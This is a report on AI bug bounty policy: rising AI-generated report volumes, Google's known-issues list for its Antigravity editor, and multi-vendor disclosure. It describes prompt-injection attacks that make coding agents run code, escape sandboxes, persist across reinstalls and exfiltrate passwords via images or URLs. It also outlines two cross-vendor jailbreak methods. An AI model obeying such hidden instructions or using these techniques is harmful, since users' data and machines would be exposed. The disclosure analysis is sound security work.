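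According to the 2026 report, the fastest-growing kinds were valid reports of leaked system prompts, which rose 557%, and of improper output handling, which rose 264%. Some of HackerOne's customers, unlike Microsoft, evidently accept reports of leaked prompts.

Reports of all kinds are still increasing quickly. Sprague put the rise on HackerOne at 76% in a year in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*. Volume at Wordfence, a WordPress security company, has risen 453% since October 2025. In March and April 2026, reports from researchers who disclosed using AI came to outnumber the rest, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). Wordfence pays the same whether or not researchers use AI, so they had little reason to hide their use of it.

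People disagree about how many of the extra reports are valid. Sprague says the valid share on HackerOne has held steady. But Sims reports in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that on the bounty programme for curl, a widely used data transfer tool, the share of reports describing a confirmed vulnerability fell from over 15% to below 5% by 2025. The team went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20. curl closed the programme in January 2026.

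Both accounts could be true, since an average across a large platform can hide a collapse in one programme, and Sprague was describing a later period. She also has a commercial interest in showing that crowdsourced research still works. Even if she is right that quality has stayed the same, triage teams have 76% more reports to check.

HackerOne counted 92,194 valid reports between July 2025 and June 2026. The average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 over two years, but the number of valid reports still open rose 131%. In a survey of 111 security leaders, respondents said validating a critical finding took 30 hours on average. The survey covered security findings in general, and an intermittent AI flaw could easily take longer to validate.

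### Caps, tiers and freezes

Apple limits how many reports a researcher may have open at once. A researcher who reaches the limit must wait 30 days before filing again but can ask for a higher limit. The limit became public in August 2026, after it affected Bynario, a seven-person security startup that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. One of the bugs could give an attacker complete control of a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times asked about the case, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

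Apple already had a more precise remedy than the cap. As of June 2026, its guidelines let it stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days if she repeatedly submits ineligible ones, including unvalidated AI findings. After more than two such pauses, it may remove her permanently. That penalty depends on the quality of her reports, while the cap can stop a researcher whose reports are all correct. 9to5Mac objected that attackers face no such limit and that Apple should improve its triage instead. Apple replies that researchers can easily get a higher limit, but Bynario's experience suggests that the process wasn't always smooth. Apple does not appear to have withdrawn the cap.

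In July, GitHub (2026) announced rules that divide researchers into two groups. A medium-severity flaw earns $2,000 in the public programme and $7,500 in a permanent invitation-only programme. A critical flaw earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the invitation-only one. Researchers can qualify for the higher rates with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Those without a good enough record on HackerOne can make up to four initial submissions to the public programme. The new rates apply to reports from 27 July 2026, and GitHub has set no end date.

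These limits are probably harder on people who find intermittent flaws. A report that takes months to confirm may occupy one of a researcher's places at Apple throughout. A newcomer at GitHub could use one of her four submissions on an accurate report that the analyst can't reproduce, and closing it could lower the score she needs to submit more.

Google's open-source bug bounty programme covers software that Google publishes for anyone to use, such as the programming language Go. In 2025 it received 192 reports and rewarded 62, according to heise. By March 2026 Google was getting so many poor AI-generated reports that it asked for stronger proof, such as a reproduction in its automated testing system, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the programme because of a rise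 in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted by Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

The freeze is narrower than some headlines suggest. Google still accepts open-source reports about supply-chain problems, such as a compromised software component, and it may take some product reports through its cloud programme. It told researchers to use its other bounty programmes, so they can still report a prompt injection in the Gemini app to the AI programme. The freeze remains in force, and Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but has not promised to reopen.

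Other programmes have tried to reduce the work of triage or make submitting reports more expensive. HackerOne now uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates automatically, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). The team behind Firedancer, a piece of cryptocurrency software, requires researchers to destroy one SOL, a unit of the Solana cryptocurrency, for each report they want considered for a bounty. Researchers lose the SOL even if their report is a duplicate, which is harsh on someone who couldn't see the earlier report. Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, has a gentler approach, a tool that can warn researchers about a likely duplicate before they submit.

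## When does a published known issue rule out new reports?

A company can reduce its triage work by publishing the weaknesses it already knows about and refusing new reports of them. A researcher who checks the list first won't spend a week on a report that earns nothing. But a published known issue as broad as "hidden text can influence the assistant" would cover nearly every prompt injection.

### Four meanings of "we already know"

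Suppose the researcher reports the hidden-email attack, and the company answers that it already knows and won't pay. It could mean four different things.

| Reply | What the company is claiming | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| This exact bug is on file | Somebody has already recorded the same attack route | An earlier record with a date, and one fix that stops both attacks |
| This class of attack is known | It has recorded the general weakness, though perhaps not this route | A description from before the report that plainly covers the attack |
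| We accept this risk | The flaw is real, and it has decided not to fix it | A recorded decision that considered this much harm, and a warning to users |
| This behaviour is intended | The product did what its designers wanted | Documentation from before the report that describes the behaviour |

A company that knows about a class of vulnerability may not know every way to exploit it, such as through the link tool. It also can't have accepted a risk it didn't understand. If its managers accepted the leak of a single message, and the researcher shows that she can take the whole mailbox, they need to decide whether to accept the larger risk.

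One way to recognise intended behaviour is to ask whether the company would change it if the repair were free. The company would repair a known bug, a known class of attack or an accepted risk, but it would leave the product alone if it was working as designed. A company that marks a report as intended behaviour while telling people it is working on a fix is therefore contradicting itself.

These replies usually mean no reward, but there are exceptions. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (2026), researcher ndevtk's collection of findings in Google products, includes a report on a way to disguise the recipient's address in Gmail's Android app. Google decided that the app was working as intended but still paid $500.

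### Google's list for Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built on Microsoft's VS Code, on 18 November 2025. Its AI agent can edit files, run commands and use a browser, and by default it decides for itself which commands need the user's approval. Two days after the launch, Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025) reported that the terms of use warned that Antigravity "is known to have certain security limitations", with risks that included data theft and unauthorised code execution.

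Researchers began reporting flaws almost at once. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, described five in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*:

- Text hidden in source code could make the agent download and run a program, if the user had kept the default setting for commands.
- The agent obeyed instructions written in characters that people can't see.
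- It used connected outside tools without asking the user.
- It could leak the contents of private files by opening a web address.
- It could leak them by loading a remote image.

Some of these flaws came from Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed, and Rehberger had reported them there in May.

By Rehberger's account, Google started its public list only after these reports began to arrive. The list was online by 21 November, in the "invalid reports" section of Google's site for bug hunters, with two entries. The first covers *data exfiltration*, the theft of data, through indirect prompt injection. Google says there that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but concedes that "there's no enforcement". The second covers code execution through prompt injection, but only when the setting for running terminal commands automatically is on Auto (the default) or the more permissive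 Turbo. If automatic execution is off, Google asks researchers to "please file a report". Neither entry covers Antigravity's browser agent.

On 25 November Google widened the first entry. *Forced Descent* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, compares the new page with Mindgard's saved copy of the earlier one. The earlier text mentioned only leaks through previews of Markdown, a simple formatting language that can include images. The new text covers "multiple vectors like Markdown, tool invocation, etc." and leaks "by other means". The developer Simon Willison quoted "by other means" on Hacker News, a discussion site, that month, which supports Mindgard's transcription. The invitation to file a report was still there in March 2026, when ndevtk quoted it. It is unclear whether Google has changed the page since.

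The wider wording mattered for findings like Rehberger's. His image leak fitted the original entry, but his web-address leak, which relied on a tool, clearly fitted only the new one. Google may have known about both routes and written the first version in a hurry. Or it may have learned about the second route from the people whose reports it then refused. The list began after the reports, so readers can't tell from it what Google knew beforehand.

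Google was also inconsistent about whether the problem was a flaw or intended behavior. Willison (2025) noted on 25 November that the listed issues earned no rewards and that Google was working to fix them, but he also quoted a researcher who said Google knew about the issue and had "flagged my report as intended behavior".

PromptArmor, a security company, published *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* without reporting privately to Google, because Google had indicated that it already knew about data exfiltration risks. In the attack it demonstrated, instructions hidden in an online coding guide led the agent to bypass a setting meant to keep it out of the file containing the user's passwords. The agent collected the passwords and told the browser agent to open an address that carried them to the attacker. Antigravity's default list of permitted sites included one where anyone can log incoming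 requests. PromptArmor said it had found three more leaks that didn't need the browser.

But the known-issues page excluded the browser agent, so it didn't rule out reports of the attack PromptArmor demonstrated. Willison made a similar mistake when he said the list covered attacks through the browser agent. If people who study these products professionally misread the exclusion, other researchers probably did too.

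### The decisions on Mindgard's report

Mindgard reported its own finding on 19 November, the day after the launch. If a user opened a malicious project and sent the agent any message, even a greeting, the agent could replace a settings file outside the project. The attacker's command would then run every time Antigravity started, even after the user uninstalled and reinstalled it. The attack worked even when both automatic execution and the agent's access to files outside the project were disabled.

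Google said on 20 November that it was investigating. The next day it closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", but explained in its message that it already knew about the issue, and linked to the list. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, after Mindgard had published its findings, Google asked about one more setting and then filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether to fix it. Google added that the flaw didn't seem severe enough for a reward, although the reward panel would look more closely.

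Google had some grounds for the first decision. The attacker's instructions were in a rules file that came with the project, and the known-issues page describes an agent that follows untrusted instructions in source code or other content. The user also had to mark the project as trusted. Mindgard replied that Antigravity is designed to obey rules files, so the attack wasn't prompt injection. This argument is fairly weak, because a stranger wrote the rules and the user never saw them.

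Mindgard had a stronger case on the settings. Google had asked on its page for reports of code execution with automatic execution off, and Mindgard had sent one. The wording Google added on 25 November was about data leaks, so it didn't cover a program that runs at every start. The trust prompt is also a poor defence when the agent won't work at all in a project the user hasn't trusted.

Mindgard's disclosure record, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), gives dates for the discovery, report and publication, but none for a fix or reward. Google may have fixed the flaw without Mindgard updating the record.

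### Findings that Google accepted

About two months later, Google accepted another report of code execution that worked with automatic execution turned off. Pillar Security found that Antigravity's file-search tool passed search terms to another program without checking them (Lisichkin, 2026, *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*). An attacker who could steer the agent with hidden text could use this to run code on the user's computer.

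The attack also worked in secure mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, which limits network access, blocks writes outside the project and runs commands in a sandbox. Antigravity treated the search as a built-in tool, so it ran the search before applying any of those restrictions. Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January 2026 according to its own timeline, or on 6 January according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026). Google accepted the report on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March.

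Google also fixed flaws that didn't depend on fooling the model. In *The Space Race*, Magid and Kupchik (2026) found that the Mac version exposed a web page containing the user's login token to other computers on the network. Google fixed this in January 2026 and paid a bounty. It didn't fix two of their other findings because it didn't think they crossed a security boundary. One of these required the attacker to already have a program running on the victim's computer. In *RCE in Google Antigravity*, sudi showed that an ordinary web page could send Antigravity's browser extension a message that wrote files to the user's computer. Google added three checks on the message's sender, and sudi thought an attacker might get past two of them but not the third.

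ndevtk's report of a secure-mode bypass involved a settings folder called .vscode. The agent could add a file there that made the editor run a command the next time the user opened the project. Microsoft's VS Code already asked for approval before its own agent edited such files, so Google had a repair it could copy. ndevtk recorded no reward or other outcome for this report. But version 2.1.1 of Antigravity, released on 22 June 2026, makes the agent ask before it touches that folder in strict mode, according to a reply to Erick_Joseph's *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* on Google's developer forum.

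### Did a broken boundary make the difference?

These decisions suggest that the known-issue rule does not exclude a report if the attack it describes breaks a limit Google promised to enforce. The attack Pillar reported bypassed secure mode with automatic execution off, so the report met the condition on Google's page. Google said it refused the two findings from Magid and Kupchik because they broke no boundary.

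However, Pillar had also found an ordinary coding error, which Google could fix by checking the search term, and perhaps that mattered more than the promise. The image leak helps to separate these explanations, because Google could fix it by stopping Antigravity from loading remote images, but its page promises no protection against leaks. In June 2026, about seven months after Google listed the problem, Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, still stole a key through an image. An available repair evidently wasn't enough by itself, which gives some support to the boundary explanation, though Google may have blocked other versions of the leak in the meantime.

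Mindgard's report fits less well. The attack it described broke two limits that users could set, but Google closed the report within 48 hours. An analyst may have matched it to the list of known issues too quickly, in which case reopening it corrected the mistake. Or Google may have thought that a user who trusts a project accepts what the agent does when following the project's rules. Google reviewed the report again because the attack broke a boundary, but as far as the record shows, Mindgard received no payment.

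The invitation to file a report applies only to the entry on code execution, so a researcher who steals files with automatic execution off can't rely on it. It also leaves out the default setting, which most people probably use. Google can reasonably say that it promised more to users who turned automatic execution off. But attacks that work on the default setting can harm many more people, and the list excludes them from rewards.

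### The case for and against a public list

Publishing a list of known issues mainly saves work. Hundreds of people may test a new product in its first week, and many of them will find the same image leak. If the company has already listed the leak, testers can look for something else, and analysts don't have to write the same rejection hundreds of times.

A list can also warn users that an agent may leak files, so they can keep valuable passwords away from it. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so a thief can't do much with them. But few users will look for safety advice in a section about invalid bug reports. Antigravity also showed new users a warning about data exfiltration. PromptArmor doubted that this would help much, because the product encourages people to run several agents in the background without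 watching them.

Publishing the list of known issues also makes it easier to hold the company to account. Mindgard could object to the change of 25 November because it had seen the earlier wording. If Google had kept the list in its internal tracker, outsiders would have had no way to notice the change.

A company can leave a flaw on its known-issues list indefinitely. According to Analytics Insight's *Google's Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch*, Google said it would post public updates while it rolled out fixes. However, the image leak still worked the following June. Once a flaw is listed, the company no longer has to pay for reports of it or explain each refusal, so it has less reason to fix it quickly.

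A broad entry can also hide separate problems with separate fixes. Dmitry Labintcev claims in *Why Google Antigravity is an Architectural House of Cards* that he sent Google more than 70 vulnerabilities in February 2026 and that it answered "infeasible to fix". Nobody else has confirmed his account, and some of the vulnerabilities may not have been real. But if Google did give one answer to all of them, several individual bugs could have been fixable even if the overall design was not.

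The most serious objection is that researchers may stop reporting worse variants. They can't know in advance whether the company will treat a finding as a new route or as another example of the listed one, and they may lose days finding out. PromptArmor's decision shows that researchers can choose not to report an attack even when the entry doesn't cover it.

### Limits on what an entry covers

A company could reduce these problems by dating each entry, keeping the old versions, and judging each report by the wording in force when it arrived. Anthropic already makes a similar promise about its bounty policy. Under this rule, Google could not use its 25 November wording to refuse a web-address leak reported on 20 November. It could still refuse the report as an ordinary duplicate, but only if it had an earlier record of the same leak.

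Entries would also be more useful if they named the content that carries the instructions, the way the data leaves and the settings that make the attack possible. For example, a researcher who reads "text in a project file can make the agent leak data by loading a remote image, under any settings" can see that a leak through a search tool is worth reporting. Attackers can read the list too, so a company may reasonably leave out some detail until it has a fix, as long as it keeps a full private record from the same date as the entry and can show it to a researcher who disagrees.

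An expiry date on each entry would pressure the company to act. If entries lasted six months, the one on data leaks would have lapsed in May 2026, and the image leak that Odson and Morris demonstrated in June would have been eligible again. But if nobody can repair a weakness, expiry would mostly lead researchers to race to submit the same attack as soon as the entry lapsed. It might be better to let the company renew an entry if it publicly explains what it has tried and why the weakness remains.

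An exception for greater impact would probably help users more than any other limit. Google's invitation is a narrow version of this, covering only one setting. A wider exception could include attacks that survive reinstallation or get past any protection the user has turned on. Mindgard's finding would have met both criteria.

The attack by Odson and Morris is harder to judge. Before leaking the key, the agent asked the user to approve a "visual debug token" without showing the command or the address involved, and the user agreed. If Antigravity is supposed to require informed approval at that point, the attack defeated that protection, and Google should treat it as more than another image leak. But the agent itself seems to have written the question in the chat, and the user had told it to do what the web page said, so Google could reply that it had never promised a check there. Even with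 a well-written exception, someone would still have to decide cases like this.

### Is it pointless to report each prompt injection?

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, on his site mbgsec, security researcher Michael Bargury argues that companies shouldn't expect private reports of most prompt injections. He says that private reporting makes sense when it gives a company time to repair a flaw, but that nobody can repair prompt injection. If a company blocks one prompt, somebody will find another, often on the same day. Calling the first one "fixed" gives users a false sense of security, because an attacker who takes over an agent can still do anything the agent can do.

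Bargury sees this as a trade-off companies make when they design a product. A more powerful agent is more useful and more dangerous, and customers need to see vivid examples of what can go wrong before they choose one. He compares prompt injections to malware. When people find a new virus, they share it quickly, usually as a *hash* (a short fingerprint of the file), so that others can recognise it, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows.

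The comparison supports openness better than it supports sharing individual attacks. A hash is useful because security software can use it to block every exact copy of a file, but blocking the exact words of a prompt achieves very little, by Bargury's own argument. Publishing a working prompt can still educate customers, but it also gives attackers something to use against people who haven't read the warning.

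Several of the Antigravity reports led to repairs that work regardless of the attacker's wording. After Google fixed the search tool, hidden text could still influence the agent, but the agent could no longer run a program by the route Pillar found. The approval step for the .vscode folder works the same way. These repairs limit what an attacker can do with prompt injection, though they don't eliminate it.

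Bargury allows for this. He says that companies can make risky choices without realising it, and that researchers should report flaws in an agent's architecture rather than particular prompts. Pillar's report, and probably ndevtk's, would fall within his exception. The remaining disagreement is about how a researcher can tell whether she has found an architectural flaw or only a particular prompt. Pillar's first report used a direct prompt injection as its demonstration, and someone who looked only at the prompt might have taken it for another example of a known problem and missed the more important flaw underneath, which was an unchecked search term.

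A researcher who has only reworded a listed attack can reasonably follow Bargury's advice. If she has found a new way for data to leave, or a protection that doesn't work, the company may be able to fix it, so it makes sense to report privately first. PromptArmor's finding included such a flaw. Google could have removed the request-logging site from its default list of permitted sites without solving prompt injection, but PromptArmor revealed the site to Google and potential attackers at the same time in a public post.

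## Who is responsible when the model or tool comes from another company?

Some of the code in Google's Antigravity came from Windsurf. Users can run it with Anthropic's Claude instead of Google's Gemini and connect it to other companies' tools. A researcher who finds a leak in a product like this has to work out which company to tell, and each may have a reason to send her to another.

### Four parties and one leak

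A typical AI feature involves four parties. The *model maker* trains the language model and often runs it on its own servers. The *application maker* builds the product around the model and decides which actions the model's output can trigger. *Tool makers* supply services that the product can use, such as a calendar or a ticket tracker. The customer turns on the feature, connects the tools and chooses the settings.

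Many products connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anyone, including the tool's maker, can write an MCP server, a program that describes what the tool can do and relays requests and results. The application usually adds those results to the text that the model reads, so hidden instructions can arrive through an MCP server as easily as through an email.

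Suppose the email assistant runs on another company's model, and an accountancy firm has connected it through MCP to the system where clients file support tickets. An attacker files a ticket containing instructions in invisible characters. When an employee asks about the day's tickets, the assistant follows the instructions and opens a web address that carries the text of a private email to the attacker. Each of the companies involved could do something about this.

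| Party | Possible fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Remove invisible characters from all input; train the model to ignore instructions in tool results | Attacks in visible text, at a lower success rate |
| Application maker | Ask the user before opening an unfamiliar address | Users who approve without reading |
| Tool maker | Remove invisible characters from tickets; mark text that strangers wrote | Attacks in visible text, and attacks through other tools |
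| Customer | Disconnect the ticket system or switch off web access | The same leak at every other customer |

The application maker has the most dependable fix, because an approval step works no matter which model the product uses or where the instructions come from. It is therefore usually best to report a leak like this one to the application maker first.

The customer's share of the responsibility depends on the settings. The *CVD Guide*, on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, from Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable *instance*, or single installation. If the assistant asks for approval by default and the accountancy firm turned that off, only the firm's instance is vulnerable, and the researcher should tell the firm. If the product has no approval step, every customer is affected.

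Rehberger demonstrated something very similar on Antigravity. In his account on Embrace The Red, a developer used an MCP tool to bring a ticket from Linear, a project-tracking service, into the chat. Hidden instructions in the ticket gave the attacker control of the developer's computer. Linear had delivered the ticket the developer asked for. Antigravity had no way to require approval for MCP tools, although users could disable individual ones. Rehberger's main recommendation was that Google require approval for any tool labeled as able to destroy data or reach the outside world. Tools that only read data could run without approval, though he pointed out that even those can leak data.

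Microsoft had already added its own check to GitHub Copilot that shows the developer what an MCP tool returned and lets her decide whether the model should see it. An application maker can evidently add such a control without waiting for the protocol or the model to change. But the developer still wouldn't see instructions written in invisible characters unless the product revealed them.

### What the rules say about other companies' code

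Google's general bounty rules exclude Google-branded sites that a vendor or partner operates, because Google can't authorise tests on the owner's behalf. Researchers have to check the small print and the site's registration records to find out who runs it, or ask Google. The rules treat cloud customers the same way. Google's bounty doesn't authorise tests of a company's own AI assistant hosted on Google Cloud, though the company can authorise them itself.

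Google pays for some problems that involve outside software. If it controls the integration or configuration but not the underlying application, the standard award is $100 to $500. A leak of sensitive data from one of its flagship AI products can earn $15,000, but the award could fall to $500 or less if the panel decided that the fault lay in a third-party integration. Google pays the highest amount available under its abuse and security tables, which should help the researcher as long as Google accepts that its own AI product leaked the data.

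Google applies a six-month blackout to newly acquired companies to allow time for internal review and repairs. Bugs that researchers report during that time typically earn nothing. After the blackout, the top reward for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on an acquired site's servers is $10,000, compared with $101,010 for Google's own most sensitive sites. The delay saves Google from paying for every bug that predates the acquisition, but it also gives a researcher who finds a serious flaw in the second month a financial reason to wait another four months before reporting it.

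OpenAI's rule that MCP tests must respect other companies' terms also limits what a researcher can show. If a ticket tracker's terms forbid security testing, the researcher can't plant hostile text there, even to test OpenAI's agent. She could write her own MCP server that returns the same text. That would show how the agent handles a hostile tool result, but not whether strangers can put such text into the real tracker.

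Microsoft went furthest in December 2025, when it announced a policy called "In Scope by Default". Under Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), a critical vulnerability with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on its online services is eligible for a bounty, whether the code belongs to Microsoft, another company or an open-source project. Microsoft also promised to do whatever it takes to fix such flaws. All its online services are now in scope by default, including new ones as soon as they launch, without the delay that Google applies to acquisitions.

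The new policy covers only critical vulnerabilities, which still excludes a lot. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as only Important if the victim must click something, so the policy wouldn't cover it, although the Copilot bounty might. Microsoft also presents the policy partly as a way to fill gaps by offering awards where no other bounty exists. It isn't clear whether a researcher could collect from both Microsoft and the maker of a component that has its own programme.

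Microsoft received more than 300 reports under the wider scope that the old rules would have excluded, according to Open Source For You's *Microsoft Adds Open Source Projects To Bug Bounty Programme* (2026). ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft awarded more than $800,000 for them. That is about 4% of the $20 million that Microsoft paid in its programme year to June 2026, although the wider scope applied for less than seven months of that year. Some of the reports were about flaws in Microsoft's own cloud services, so the total doesn't show how often researchers found serious problems in third-party code.

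### How every party can refuse the same report

Piao and colleagues found in their survey of AI companies' policies that Brave, which makes a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, doesn't accept "issues with models" as valid vulnerabilities. This is partly reasonable because an application maker usually can't retrain a model it gets from someone else. But if read broadly, the exclusion could cover the ticket leak, which happens because the model follows instructions in a stranger's text.

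If the application maker refuses the report on those grounds, the researcher might send it to the model maker, which could answer that the model only responded to the text it received and that none of the company's own products leaked anything. Anthropic's bounty excludes issues with model responses, and OpenAI's security bounty requires a further impact on a service in its scope. The maker of the ticket system could say its server returned the right ticket. The accountancy firm probably has no bounty programme, and it could say it used the product's default settings.

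Each of these answers could be accurate and still leave the leak unfixed. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a refusal normally becomes public only if the researcher writes about it.

A researcher can answer the claim that a problem lies in the model by repeating the attack with a different model. Rehberger did this with the Antigravity editor, though his aim was to show the danger, not to assign blame. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both tended to refuse when a source code file contained instructions to download and run a program, but with a few tricks he got each of them to do it. Both attacks used the same editor, which by default let the model decide which commands were safe. Rehberger argues that a model's refusal is only a suggestion and can't serve as a security boundary.

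The model makers may still be responsible, since two models can share a weakness. But the result shows that switching suppliers wouldn't have fixed the problem and that Google could have limited the damage in its editor. If a researcher describes the ticket leak as "the assistant opens unfamiliar addresses without asking", the application maker has something it can fix and can less easily dismiss the report as an issue with the model.

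### Flaws that come with the code or the model

Rehberger found that Antigravity could leak files through web addresses and remote images, and both flaws came from Windsurf. He had reported flaws in Windsurf's code to the company long before Google paid for a non-exclusive licence to it, at a price he describes as about $2.4 billion. He also discussed such flaws publicly in August 2025, three months before Google released Antigravity.

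As worded, Google's six-month blackout doesn't cover this case, because Google licensed the code and released the product as its own. Google relied on a list of known issues instead. Google pays only the first reporter, but it is unclear who that is, because a report to Windsurf isn't a report to Google. Either Google had learned of the flaws from Windsurf's records and released a product it knew was vulnerable, or somebody who reported them in November was telling Google something new.

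A company that buys or licenses code could avoid this by asking for the seller's open vulnerability reports, along with their dates and the researchers' names. It could then fix the flaws before launch and treat those researchers as the first to report them. Windsurf might not have been free to share everything, particularly if it had promised researchers confidentiality, but some of the findings were already public.

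When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, Rehberger reported that the company's models follow instructions written in invisible characters. He says Google has not dealt with the problem in the model or in the API (the interface through which other software uses it), so every application built on Gemini inherits it. He demonstrated the problem in Jules, Google's coding agent, before he found it in Antigravity. He also found Gemini 3 exceptionally good at reading hidden text, so a model upgrade can make an application easier to attack even if its maker hasn't changed the code.

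Removing the characters at the API would protect all these applications at once. The characters have few legitimate uses, though some flag emoji need them. Each application maker could also remove them before sending text to the model, and Rehberger suggests that development teams automatically scan their code for them. If Google leaves the work to application makers, some won't know that they need to do it.

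Model makers have been slow to act on such reports before. Piao and colleagues report that a team led by Boucher told several companies that a single imperceptible change to a text's encoding could disrupt their commercial language systems. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

### One technique that works on ten products

Suppose the hidden-character attack works on ten assistants from ten companies, all using the same model. If each repair counts as one flaw, there is one flaw when the model maker removes the characters for everybody, and there are ten when it declines and each application maker needs its own repair. The count therefore depends on a decision that the researcher may not learn about for months.

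CERT/CC distinguishes between *vertical* and *horizontal* supply chains. In a vertical chain, many products depend on one vulnerable component, such as ten assistants built on the same model. One company writes the fix and the others have to adopt it. CERT/CC warns that each step between that company and the user makes the fix less likely to arrive on time. In a horizontal chain, several companies have the same weakness in products they built separately, such as a jailbreak that works on ten separately trained models, and each company must write its own fix.

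Bounty programmes generally check for duplicates only in their own records. The researcher could therefore be the first to report the flaw at all ten companies and collect ten rewards, or $50,000 at $5,000 each. This is arguably fair, because each company learns that its own users are at risk and she had to test each product. But once she has the technique, testing the tenth assistant may take only a few minutes. Ten rewards also give her a reason to report to the application makers before the model maker, whose fix would also protect products she doesn't know about.

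Google's rules for ordinary web flaws suggest an alternative. If a flaw in a Google product affects a significant part of the internet because other sites have built that product in, Google puts the flaw in its top reward tier. A script-injection flaw that would earn $10,000 in a normal Google application then earns $20,000. A model maker could likewise pay more for a weakness that reaches many applications, and the application makers could pay only for flaws specific to their products, such as a missing approval step. This would work only if the model maker accepted the report.

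When products depend on a shared component, the researcher should normally tell the component's maker first. CERT/CC's guide describes how a vendor may release a patch privately to affected downstream companies before announcing the flaw. But it makes little sense to delay telling an application maker that can stop a serious leak immediately when the model maker can only retrain.

#### The jailbreaks of April 2025

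CERT/CC has handled at least one AI case on this scale. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on several chatbots with almost the same wording. In the first, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it. In the second, the user asks how the model should not reply to a request, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. CERT/CC listed eight services affected by the first jailbreak and seven by the second, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

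CERT/CC published one note with a numbered entry for each of the two techniques. It recorded each company's status separately under both entries, which showed who had responded. A bounty programme couldn't copy this directly, because someone would have to decide how several companies should share one payment. The note works well as a record, since anyone who rediscovers the nested fiction technique on another chatbot can see that it isn't new.

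CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published its note on 25 April. OpenAI had 50 days' notice and X had 17. CERT/CC typically waits 45 days after first trying to contact a company before it publishes, unless it agrees on another date with the reporter. The note names Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services, but its list of companies' responses has no entry for Microsoft.

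DeepSeek was the only one of the seven companies in that list with a statement. It called the behaviour a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said its model had hallucinated the system prompt it apparently revealed. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by one of the jailbreaks, although CERT/CC's own description names DeepSeek among the services affected by both. Yet CERT/CC also wrote that various companies had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some may have replied privately or after the list was last updated, but a reader can't tell which services changed.

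A model maker can decline to call something a vulnerability while other companies change their products because of the same report. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but was more worried that one method worked on so many systems. A company that looks only at its own chatbot could easily miss that the method works on others.

#### When to bring in a coordinator

CERT/CC suggests that researchers ask for its help when several companies may be affected and the researcher has had no reply, or doesn't know who they all are. If CERT/CC accepts the case, it tries to contact the companies, can help notify those further down the supply chain, and plans a public note. This would suit the case of the ten assistants, because the researcher knows about ten products but the model maker may have thousands of customers.

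CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* says that a coordinator will almost certainly either miss a downstream company or have some companies ready to publish while others catch up. If the ready companies wait a long time, their users stay exposed when the companies could have announced a fix. If they publish early, they expose the users of companies that don't have a fix yet. The choice is harder with a jailbreak because some companies may never have a complete fix.

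### Who has to pass a report on?

Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either run a disclosure programme and forward relevant reports to the model maker, or name the AI services they depend on and direct researchers to those companies' policies. The second option takes almost no effort, but it works only if the model maker accepts reports about other companies' products. It also leaves the researcher to decide which company is at fault, which is hard to tell from outside.

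Forwarding is better for a leak like the one in the ticket example, because the application maker can see which model version was running and what text it received, and the model maker needs those details. The developers that Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted to know the model, its version, where the user was and how the user reached it. Claude, for example, can be used through Anthropic's website, its API or a product such as Cursor. Most of the reporting forms in the study asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

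A forwarded report should also include the researcher's name and the date she sent it. Otherwise, the model maker might credit the application maker, or reward somebody who found the same weakness later.

Companies have little incentive to forward reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to notify all the companies must fill in a different form for each one. FLARE-AI, a form by Longpre and colleagues, is meant to replace these with a single submission. When the researcher names an affected model, the system adds the relevant developers, security teams, coordinators and databases to the distribution list, and the researcher decides whether to send the report.

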